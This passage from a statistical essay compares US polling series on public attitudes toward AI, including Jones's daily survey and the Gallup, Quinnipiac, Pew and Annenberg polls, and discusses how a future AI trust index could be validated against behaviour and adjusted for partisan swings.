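The most frequent readings come from Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University who pays for the survey personally. Since April 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 respondents a day through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Respondents rate their agreement with further AI development on a seven-point scale, which Jones scores from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). The 8,551 interviews up to the end of May 2026 cost about 40 cents each, or roughly $3,400 in total.

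Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones gives each average a margin of error of about 0.05, which looks too small. The published comparison of men's and women's answers implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6. An average of 330 such answers has a margin of error of about 0.18, so the fall of 0.53 has a margin of error of about 0.25. Support fell among these respondents, but the fall could be from about 0.3 to 0.8 points.

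Those two averages also don't show that support rose before it fell. Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily figures, joined at the date that gave the best fit. That date was 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, so the turning point probably fell between mid-March and late May. Support rose by 0.41 points per year until then and fell by 0.98 points per year afterwards. By the end of May 2026, it had therefore dropped about 1.1 points from its peak, twice the net change.

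Jones calls this analysis speculative. A statistical test gave strong evidence that the slope changed, but the method can only fit two straight lines. If support had dropped sharply in the summer of 2025 and then stayed level, the lines would still have shown a steady decline. They explain only about a quarter of the variation in the daily averages, though that is roughly what one would expect with 11 people a day. Jones publishes the individual answers, so anyone can fit a different shape.

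April 2024 may also be a misleading starting point, because support could have been unusually high that year. From 2020 to 2022, Jones ran a weekly survey with a similar question, and its average in April 2022 was equivalent to 0.48 on the present scale, almost the same as in May 2026. However, the wording was different and the margin of error was about 0.35, so the two series can't be joined.

The sample is the series' main weakness. Only 5 percent of respondents are 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults, and support has fallen faster among the young. Jones estimates that the yearly decline is about 0.09 points smaller for each decade of age. The respondents are perhaps eight years younger than the average adult, so correcting for age would slow the decline by only about 0.07 points a year. A change in who uses Prolific is harder to rule out. Jones had also used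 up nearly a tenth of the roughly 90,000 eligible members by May 2026. If the people keenest on AI had answered first, support would have fallen gradually, but that wouldn't explain why it rose for the first year.

Jones predicts that average support will be +0.01 in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027. A full month of answers has a margin of error of about 0.17, so a December figure slightly above or below zero would fit the prediction equally well.

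### Series with two or more readings

Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share choosing more harm fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in the 2026 results, which Semafor covered in late July.

Young adults' views began to worsen while the national figure was still improving. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share choosing more harm fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

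Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in the respondent's day-to-day life, and offers no middle answer. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 44 percent expected more harm in April 2025 and 55 percent did in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent, while the share without an opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent. On balance, most of the new pessimists had previously been undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, the share of pessimists rose from 54 to 62 percent. The same question about education showed a similar change, with the share expecting more harm rising from 54 to 64 percent.

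In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University again asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in daily life. Fifty-three percent expected more harm and 34 percent expected more good, almost the same as in March.

YouGov's series are more mixed. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 32 percent of adults in August 2025 expected AI to have positive effects on society. The figure was 31 percent when YouGov (2026) repeated the question in April. Another YouGov release (2026) reports no significant change in answers about the economy and jobs between September 2025 and February 2026. But two other releases suggest growing worry. One, based on a September poll, is headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The other, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*,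 reports more fear of extinction than in 2023 among liberals, but not among conservatives.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best evidence on change within one sample. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent.

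| Series | Subject | Sample | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Support for further AI development | Opt-in, 11 people a day | Average 0.99 (spring 2024), 0.46 (May 2026) |
| Gallup | More harm, more good or equal | Probability, yearly | More harm: 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm or good in daily life | Probability, roughly 1,500 in each of the first two polls | More harm: 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
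| YouGov | Effects on society | Opt-in, 1,122 in the first poll | Positive: 32% (August 2025), 31% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the country over ten years | Probability, about 1,300, mostly the same people | Negative: 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

Annenberg asked the same people twice about AI's impact on the country. Their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.64, close to the 0.6 assumed in the earlier discussion of panels, although Annenberg used a five-step scale rather than a yes-or-no question. Comparing the same people reduced the margin of error on the change in negative views from 4.8 points to 3.7.

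The narrower margin helps to show whether opinion was still getting worse in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure had risen by about a point a month up to March. At that pace, negative views in Annenberg's survey would have risen by about 4 points between its two rounds. That is outside the range for people surveyed in both rounds, which runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. Together with Quinnipiac's flat result in September, this suggests that by the spring of 2026 expectations had stopped worsening, or were at least worsening much more slowly. Jones's trend continues downwards until the end of May, but it is weak evidence against a levelling-off because it was fitted as a straight line, which can't show one.

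### Why Pew's figure hardly moved

The surveys disagree less when they are compared over the same years. Pew found 52 percent more concerned than excited in both 2023 and 2026, and the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm was also about the same in both years. The surveys differ on the years in between. Pew's figure fell 2 points by June 2025 and then recovered, whereas Gallup's fell 9 points and then rose 8. Quinnipiac first asked its question in April 2025, the month of Jones's estimated peak in support, so it could record any fall after the peak but not the rise before it.

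Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) also found that positive sentiment had risen modestly over the previous year, which fits the improvement in Gallup's and Jones's figures. Unlike Pew, it found slightly more excitement than concern, but this is a difference in level, and convergent validity requires agreement only about the direction of change.

It is still unclear why Pew's measure of concern about AI rose only 2 points in the year to 2026, while measures of perceived harm rose 8 points in Gallup's survey and 11 in Quinnipiac's.

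Chance can explain some of the difference between the Pew and Quinnipiac results, but not all of it. If Pew's 2025 survey was as precise as its 2026 one, its 2-point rise has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the actual rise in concern could be 4 points. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise has a margin of about 5 points, assuming a design effect like NORC's. The two rises differ by 9 points, which is more than their combined margin of a little over 5.

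Annual timing does not seem to explain why Pew's trend differs from Jones's, although a pollster who asks once a year can miss a rise and fall between two readings. Jones's fitted lines suggest that if Jones had asked only in the months when Pew did, support would have been about 0.1 points above its starting level in August 2024, a quarter of a point above it in June 2025 and 0.7 points below it around June 2026. Those readings would have understated the peak but easily caught the fall. Pew asked in June of both 2025 and 2026, so if its question measured the same attitude as Jones's, it should have caught most of the fall too.

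The type of sample doesn't explain the pattern either. Opinion worsened among Jones's volunteers and in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's probability samples, but stayed flat in Pew's probability panel and on YouGov's question to its opt-in panel. Repeated interviewing might have made the answers of Pew's panel members unusually stable, but Gallup also uses a standing panel, and opinion still worsened there. A particular panel could still be unusual in some other way, and the only way to find out would be to ask Pew's question of Gallup's panel, or Gallup's question of Pew's.

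YouGov's flat result is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. With about 1,100 people in each poll, the margin of error on a change would be roughly 5 points. In Quinnipiac's data, the positive share fell by only 4 points even though pessimism rose by 11, so YouGov's measure of positive views could easily have missed the same change in opinion. The share choosing "more good" in Gallup's survey also fell only slightly, to 9 percent, and Pew's excited share fell by a single point. In all four surveys, few people with a positive view abandoned it. The surveys differ mainly in how many people in the middle, or without an opinion, turned negative.

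That makes the middle option a more plausible explanation. In June 2025, 38 percent of Pew's respondents said they were equally concerned and excited. Suppose the share of this group leaning towards concern rose from 40 to 60 percent over the following year, but they all still chose "equally". Pew's figures would not have changed, but a question without a middle option would have shown pessimism rising by 7.6 points.

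YouGov's polls show how strongly the answer options affect the share of people who give a positive answer. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative, and 16 percent chose "mostly" or "entirely" positive, the only positive options. About a month later, YouGov offered "somewhat" and "very" positive instead, and 31 percent chose one of them.

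But a middle option does not always hide change. Gallup also offers one, and the share choosing it shrank as the share saying AI does more harm than good grew. The explanation works only if people are less likely to move away from Pew's middle answer than from Gallup's. That is possible, because the two answers mean different things. Saying that AI does equal amounts of harm and good is a judgement about the world, which news of layoffs could change. Someone who is equally excited and concerned about AI has mixed feelings, and might still have them after hearing the same news.

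There is good evidence that the surveys' questions measure different attitudes. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Annenberg's respondents, while the same people's expectations for the country did not change. Sampling and timing cannot explain that difference, because both answers came from the same group. Since 2023, the share of Gallup's respondents who think AI does worse than people has also fallen, by 7 points for driving and 5 points for giving medical advice. People can consider AI more capable without expecting it to do less harm.

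Trust in AI for some tasks has risen slightly. Ipsos (2026) asked the same questions in late July 2025 and late July 2026. The share of respondents who trusted AI to create advertising rose from 24 to 31 percent, and the share who trusted it to read medical test results rose from 14 to 18 percent. The share who trusted it to judge how well new medicines work fell from 13 to 11 percent. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the rise for advertising is clearly statistically significant and the rise for medical tests is barely so. Over much the same period, answers to Quinnipiac's trust question stayed flat and answers to its harm question became more negative.

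Another possibility is that worry grew stronger among people who were already worried. Pew's question would miss this, because somebody who has already chosen "more concerned than excited" has no stronger option. But the average on Jones's scale would fall by half a point if half the respondents moved down one step, for instance from "strongly agree" to "agree", even if no supporter became an opponent. Comparing the share who disagree in each year of Jones's public data would show whether this happened. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Quinnipiac's question also records only which side people are on, and its figure rose.

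Given the existing data, chance, annual timing and the type of sample are therefore unlikely to be complete explanations. We can't separate the effect of the middle option from that of the difference in attitude, because no pollster has changed one and kept the other the same. Pew could test the middle option's effect by dropping it for a random half of its sample. My best guess is that the attitude matters more, since Gallup's figure moved despite its middle option.

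### What a monthly probability sample would have shown

If a survey the size of Michigan's had asked Pew's and Quinnipiac's questions every month since 2023, single months would have been too noisy, but three-month averages would have been precise enough to show an 11-point jump in pessimism from one quarter to the next in the summer of 2025. A steady rise over the year would not have stood out in any single quarter, but it would have shown up in a comparison across two quarters. Quinnipiac's two readings are equally consistent with a sudden jump and a steady rise.

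Even one extra survey can help show when a change happened. NORC asked about AI use in April, August and November 2025, and found that use rose between April and August, then held steady. With only the April and November surveys, a steady rise over the whole period would have looked just as likely.

Monthly readings would also reveal seasonal patterns. In Annenberg's survey, the share of adults using AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in February and March to 16 percent in June and July, and among those under 30 it fell from 25 to 14 percent. Students on holiday may explain some of this, but daily use also fell among people over 65. If Annenberg had more than one year of data, it could check whether use drops every summer. Pollsters who compare attitudes in a spring survey with those in an autumn one could likewise mistake a seasonal change for a trend.

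Frequent surveys with too few respondents have a different problem. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 percent unfavourably in September, but 46 and 45 percent in early October. That raises the balance score by 10 points in a month, just after YouGov had reported that concerns were rising quickly. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on such a change would be about 8 points for simple random samples and 11 with NORC's design effect. The increase may reflect a real recovery or a sample unusually favourable to AI, and later polls are needed to determine which.

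The same people would have answered both questions in the monthly survey, so it would also have shown whether those who came to expect more harm still called themselves equally concerned and excited. Its return interviews would have shown how many of the new pessimists had been undecided six months earlier.

Two projects now come closer to this design. *Americans on AI*, Herbert's tracker announced in July 2026, does not yet appear to have published any results. In November, Epoch AI (2026) began a monthly tracker in which Ipsos asks a fixed set of questions about people's use of AI services at home and at work. Epoch AI (2026) also polled 2,021 adults from Ipsos' probability panel in March, but several questions have changed since, so comparable readings start in November. Both projects began too late to cover 2025, and the only daily record among these series for the summer of that year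 still comes from Jones's 11 volunteers.

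## What the index predicts and how party politics moves it

Several surveys can agree on a trend that is unrelated to what people do. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a measure forecasts a later outcome it should be related to. For the Michigan index, that outcome is consumer spending. Economists have tested this relationship for decades, and their results depend a good deal on which test they use.

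### Sentiment and spending

The simplest test of the Michigan index is whether it moves with consumer spending. The Chicago Fed compared the index with yearly growth in inflation-adjusted spending over rolling ten-year windows. The correlation averaged 0.69 before 2020, so the two shared roughly half of their variation, but it is now close to zero. The correlation for the Conference Board's index has fallen less, from 0.60 to about 0.35.

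A correlation of this kind doesn't show that sentiment comes first, since a recession can lower sentiment and spending at the same time. To test whether the index predicts spending, economists have to use earlier readings. *Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?* (Garrett, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2003) reports the results of one such test, by Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox in 1994. Past sentiment on its own explained about 14 percent of the variation in spending growth. Once the model included other indicators, sentiment explained only an additional 3 percent.

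Bram and Ludvigson (1998), in *Does Consumer Confidence Forecast Household Expenditure?*, show how this stricter test works. They fitted a model of this form twice, first without the sentiment term and then with it:

*spending growth = constant + effects of other indicators + effect of past sentiment + chance*

The other indicators were the previous four quarters of spending growth, labour income, stock prices and a short-term interest rate. Any improvement in the second version comes from adding sentiment. The Conference Board's index improved the forecasts for several kinds of spending, and Michigan's did less well. Ludvigson (2004), in *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending*, likewise concluded that confidence surveys contain some information about later spending, but that other economic and financial figures already include much of it.

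An index can fail the stricter test and still measure sentiment well. People know what they earn and hear when the stock market falls, so their answers overlap with official figures. Forecasters kept using the index because it comes out earlier than most of those figures, but recently the earlier release has not helped much. When the Chicago Fed simulated forecasts using only the data available at the time, models with the Michigan index mostly did worse from 2022 onwards than a model without any sentiment measure.

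The full questionnaire may be more useful than the index alone. Barnes and Olivei found that Michigan's questions about prices and interest rates helped predict spending in ways the index did not, though the gain was modest. Similarly, a question about trusting AI with medical advice might predict its use for that purpose better than a general index of trust would.

### Why honest answers might stop predicting spending

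Michigan's measurement problems since 2024 may explain part of the weaker link between the index and spending, but the link could weaken even if people answered accurately. The index counts each adult roughly equally, while people who spend more have a larger effect on national spending. In October 2026, the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers reported a steep drop in sentiment among people with lower incomes or small stock portfolios. If those households cut back while richer ones spend more, the index can fall as total spending rises.

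People also have to buy many things whatever their mood, so a family angry about grocery prices will still buy groceries. The Chicago Fed mentions affordability as one proposed explanation for the gap between sentiment and the economic figures. The pandemic matters too, because the latest ten-year window includes 2020, when spending collapsed partly because shops and restaurants were closed. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the Chicago Fed finds that the correlation had begun to weaken before 2020 and stayed weak after the recession ended.

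Sentiment and spending had also diverged earlier. Garrett and colleagues note that the two main indices fell by about 21 percent on average between September 2001 and March 2003, while spending grew by 4.9 percent.

### What could an AI index predict?

*Adoption* is the closest equivalent to spending and the easiest outcome to measure, but it is a weak check on trust because people don't always choose the AI systems they use. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer moves all its invoices to an AI system. Her use goes from occasional to daily in a week, and her trust may fall as she finds the system's mistakes. Gallup notes that trust in businesses' use of AI slipped even as businesses built it into more of their products and workplaces. A tracker should compare trust with voluntary use, such as use outside work or subscriptions people buy with their own money.

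*Delegation* better matches the definition of trust as willingness to rely on a system. The outcome is whether people let an AI system finish a task, such as paying a bill, without checking the work. Asking people whether they would do so is not an outside check, because the answer comes from the same survey. Researchers could offer respondents a small bonus for solving a problem and let them choose between solving it themselves and handing it to an AI system. The stakes would be low, however, and someone who would delegate a puzzle might not delegate a tax return. Companies' records show real delegation, but only by their own customers, and a company could change the figure overnight by changing a default setting.

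*Votes on data centres* have the advantage of being official decisions with consequences. But people may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or land, without having any view on whether chatbots are reliable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in June and July 2026 that 60 percent of heavy AI users opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 64 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. Yet 29 percent of the heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54 percent of the other group. A local vote might therefore be a fair test of an index of support for AI infrastructure, but it would be a poor test of an index of trust.

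*Support for laws* is even harder to use. In the same survey, 68 percent of adults and 63 percent of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People may want regulation because they distrust AI, or because they rely on it and want it to stay safe. Support for a law is also measured by survey, so if the sample misses a certain kind of person, the trust index and the support figure will have the same error. Laws that legislators pass avoid this problem, but they depend on lobbying and on who controls the legislature.

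Of the four, delegation seems the best check on trust, followed by voluntary adoption. Neither would quickly give an AI index a forecasting record like Michigan's, because a new tracker would have only 20 quarters of data after five years, and Bram and Ludvigson had almost 30 years of quarterly data.

Repeat interviews offer a faster test. Suppose a tracker interviews 1,000 people who don't let AI make payments for them, half of whom say they trust AI. Six months later, 15 percent of the trusting half have started letting AI make payments, compared with 8 percent of the others. The 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so trust predicted behaviour in this group. Michigan's targets imply about 3,100 second interviews a year, which would be enough for a test of this size. Even if trust predicts individual behaviour, it might not forecast national adoption. For example,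 a fall in prices could lead trusting and distrustful people alike to start using AI.

### An index that predicts nothing

One could also argue that an AI index doesn't need to predict anything. Economists have little use for a sentiment index that doesn't improve their forecasts, because they can measure spending directly, but researchers can measure public trust only by asking people. If half the public stopped trusting AI systems but had to keep using them at work, adoption figures would not change. The survey would be the only record of that distrust, which a legislator would have good reason to want to know about.

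The objection is that without an outside check, it is hard to tell a change in opinion from a fault in the survey. Economists became suspicious of Michigan's index partly because spending held up while the index fell. If an AI index fell by 20 points, its designers and critics could disagree about whether the fall was real, and neither side could prove its case without something to compare the index with.

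Some respondents may also answer to show support for their party. A 2015 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, cited in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Wang, Koh and Monninger, 2026), found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about economic facts when they were paid for correct answers. Researchers can't use this method for trust in AI, because no level of trust is the correct answer.

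The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single series, but it doesn't make a record of opinion worthless. Other surveys, respondents' explanations and the six-month test above can expose many faults. If a tracker has no forecasting record, its staff should present it as a measure of opinion and not promise that it will show where adoption or regulation is heading.

### Democrats, Republicans and the Michigan index

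Party politics has a large effect on economic sentiment. People whose party holds the White House are consistently more cheerful about the economy, and when the presidency changes parties, the two sides swap places. According to Hsu, this pattern goes back at least to the Reagan administration. The two recent lows in the index show how strong it is. Both columns are web readings:

| | June 2022 (Democratic president) | May 2026 (Republican president) |
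|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62.8 | 32.8 |
| Independents | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Republicans | 31.3 | 84.6 |
| Everyone | 46.3 | 44.8 |

The national figure changed by 1.5 points, while sentiment fell by 30 points among Democrats and rose by 53 among Republicans. Someone who saw only the Republican figures would think the economy had recovered strongly.

Hsu argues that the national index is nevertheless reliable, because independents alone show nearly the same trend. This supports the index's direction more than its level, since independents were 4 to 6 points below the national figure in both months in the table. Independents' sentiment was almost the same at the two lows, which is another reason not to make much of the May 2026 record. The similarity between the national and independent trends also depends on the two parties roughly balancing each other, and the trends could diverge if one party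 grew or reacted much more strongly than the other.

Midterm elections may also affect sentiment. Econbrowser shows that after the November 2026 elections, Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction to those of Democrats and independents. The national index rose by 4.2 points in early December, so Democrats and independents were presumably the ones who became more hopeful. So far, only December's preliminary reading comes entirely from interviews after the election.

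Partisan swings in sentiment seem to have little effect on what people buy. *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023) found large partisan shifts in expectations after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but no effect on household spending in administrative records.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. Republicans' estimates of the chance of higher national unemployment fell by 11.2 percentage points after the 2024 election, and Democrats' fell by 7.7 points after the 2020 election. People's estimates of their own chance of losing a job hardly changed. In the researchers' model of household spending, the results were close to actual spending when households acted on their own job risk, but the two parties' spending diverged far more than it really did when households treated their view of national unemployment as their own risk.

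Most of the interviews behind this result did not record a party, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from traits such as age, education and income. Among respondents who had named a party, the method was right only 56.7 percent of the time, and errors like these can hide real differences. But the same errors affected the comparison of answers about national unemployment, where a large gap still appeared.

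*Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption* (Kamdar and Ray, 2023), however, argues from survey and consumption data that party affiliation plays a central role in both expectations and consumption. The administrative records seem the stronger evidence for the two elections they cover, but they don't rule out an effect on spending at other times or on particular purchases.

Wang and colleagues class two of Michigan's five questions, those about the country, as national and the other three as personal. Answers to the national questions swing more at elections. In an AI index, answers to the two draft questions about the country would probably swing the most too.

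### Is AI becoming a party issue?

For years Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats, but Pew found the two parties about equally concerned in 2025. In the daily survey by Jones, Republicans' average support for AI development has exceeded Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The exact month of the change is uncertain because the survey reaches only about 330 people a month. If a third of them belong to each party, the difference between the party averages has a margin of error of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale.

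Jones suggests that people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. Jones also considers other explanations, including that Democrats dislike Elon Musk and that an increasingly commercial technology appeals to Republicans.

Ideology shows a similar split. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The size of the party gap, however, depends very much on the question. These are percentages from the summer and early autumn of 2026:

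| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53 | 45 | 29 |
| Government has regulated AI too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80 | 61 | 58 |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 69 | 53 | 54 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41 | 46 | 36 |

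The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no partisan gap in July, when between 84 and 87 percent of each group saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. This result and YouGov's can both be right, because nearly everyone sees some risk but Democrats are more likely to call it very serious. A tracker that reported only the share who saw any risk would miss most of the partisan difference.

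Party differences may affect answers to personal questions more than Michigan's record suggests. In February and March, 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. That gap is twice as large as the same survey's gap on AI's impact on the country. It may come from differences in age and occupation, in which case it wouldn't reverse after an election, but one survey under one president isn't enough to tell.

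Some recent changes have little to do with party. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans between Annenberg's two surveys. Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses' use of AI most, but their trust also fell furthest in the past year, from 41 to 35 percent. It fell while their party held power, which suggests that holding power is not all that affects trust.

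### How party can distort a trend

A change in the partisan make-up of a sample can look like a change in opinion. As with meaning drift, the size of the effect is the share of the sample that changes times the difference between the two groups. In May 2026, Republicans scored 51.8 points higher than Democrats on Michigan's index. If 3 percent of the sample had been Republicans instead of Democrats, the index would have been 1.6 points higher, enough to erase the difference from the June 2022 low. AI questions are less vulnerable at present. The partisan gap on YouGov's question about very serious risks is 24 points, so the same change would alter the national figure by only 0.7 points.

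This matters because the share of Republicans in Michigan's sample has fallen below its earlier range since March 2025. Hsu thinks the public may have changed, and cites Gallup's finding that Americans moved towards the Democrats that year. The sample also has about the right mix of people from Democratic and Republican counties. Checking that mix would show if the survey reached too few people in Republican areas, but not if Republicans everywhere had become less willing to answer, because the mix of counties would stay the same.

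The gap in trust between political groups can also change because people switch affiliation. Suppose a survey includes 100 Republicans and 100 independents, and 50 of the Republicans and 35 of the independents trust AI. Then ten Republicans who distrust AI start calling themselves independents. Trust rises from 50 to 56 percent among Republicans and falls from 35 to 32 percent among independents. The two groups appear to be moving apart, although nobody has changed their mind about AI and the overall figure is still 85 people out of 200. One in five of the Michigan survey's returning respondents switch affiliation, so this is a realistic danger.

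Michigan's staff ask about party at the end of the interview so that the question doesn't make people think about politics while they judge the economy. An AI tracker should do the same. This only partly solves the problem, because a question about the country's future can make people think of the president even before they are asked about party.

Publishing results by party shows whether a national change comes from one side or both, but the figures for each party are less precise than the national ones. With 250 Republicans in a monthly sample, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 6 points, and a change between two months has a margin of almost 9 points, so quarterly figures would be more sensible. For people who are interviewed again, the staff can keep using the party they named in their first interview, so that switching labels doesn't create a false trend.

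Weighting the sample to a fixed share of Democrats and Republicans would be a mistake. In the example above, it would give extra weight to the 90 remaining Republicans, who are more trusting, and raise the national figure even though nothing had happened. Weighting to past votes is safer because the official election result doesn't change when people relabel themselves. The staff would ask people whom they voted for in the last presidential election and adjust the sample to match that result.

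Adjusting for past votes also has problems. Some people misremember or misreport their vote, others did not vote, and the population changes every month as new adults join it and older voters die. The adjustment also assumes that a party's voters who answer surveys resemble those who don't. A tracker could record people's votes soon after the election for use in later interviews, but on Michigan's schedule most of those people would leave the survey within a year. It could reasonably publish the index with and without the adjustment, because a large gap would suggest a problem with the sample.

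These remedies would not remove a real swing in opinion after an election, and should not, but they would help show what kind of swing it was. Michigan's data cover many changes of president, whereas Jones's series covers one. If a tracker starts in 2027, it will have more than a year of readings by party before the 2028 presidential election. If Democrats then win the White House and become more favourable to AI than Republicans within a few months, that would support Jones's idea about power. If Republicans stay more favourable, AI has probably become a lasting point of difference between the parties, as climate change did.
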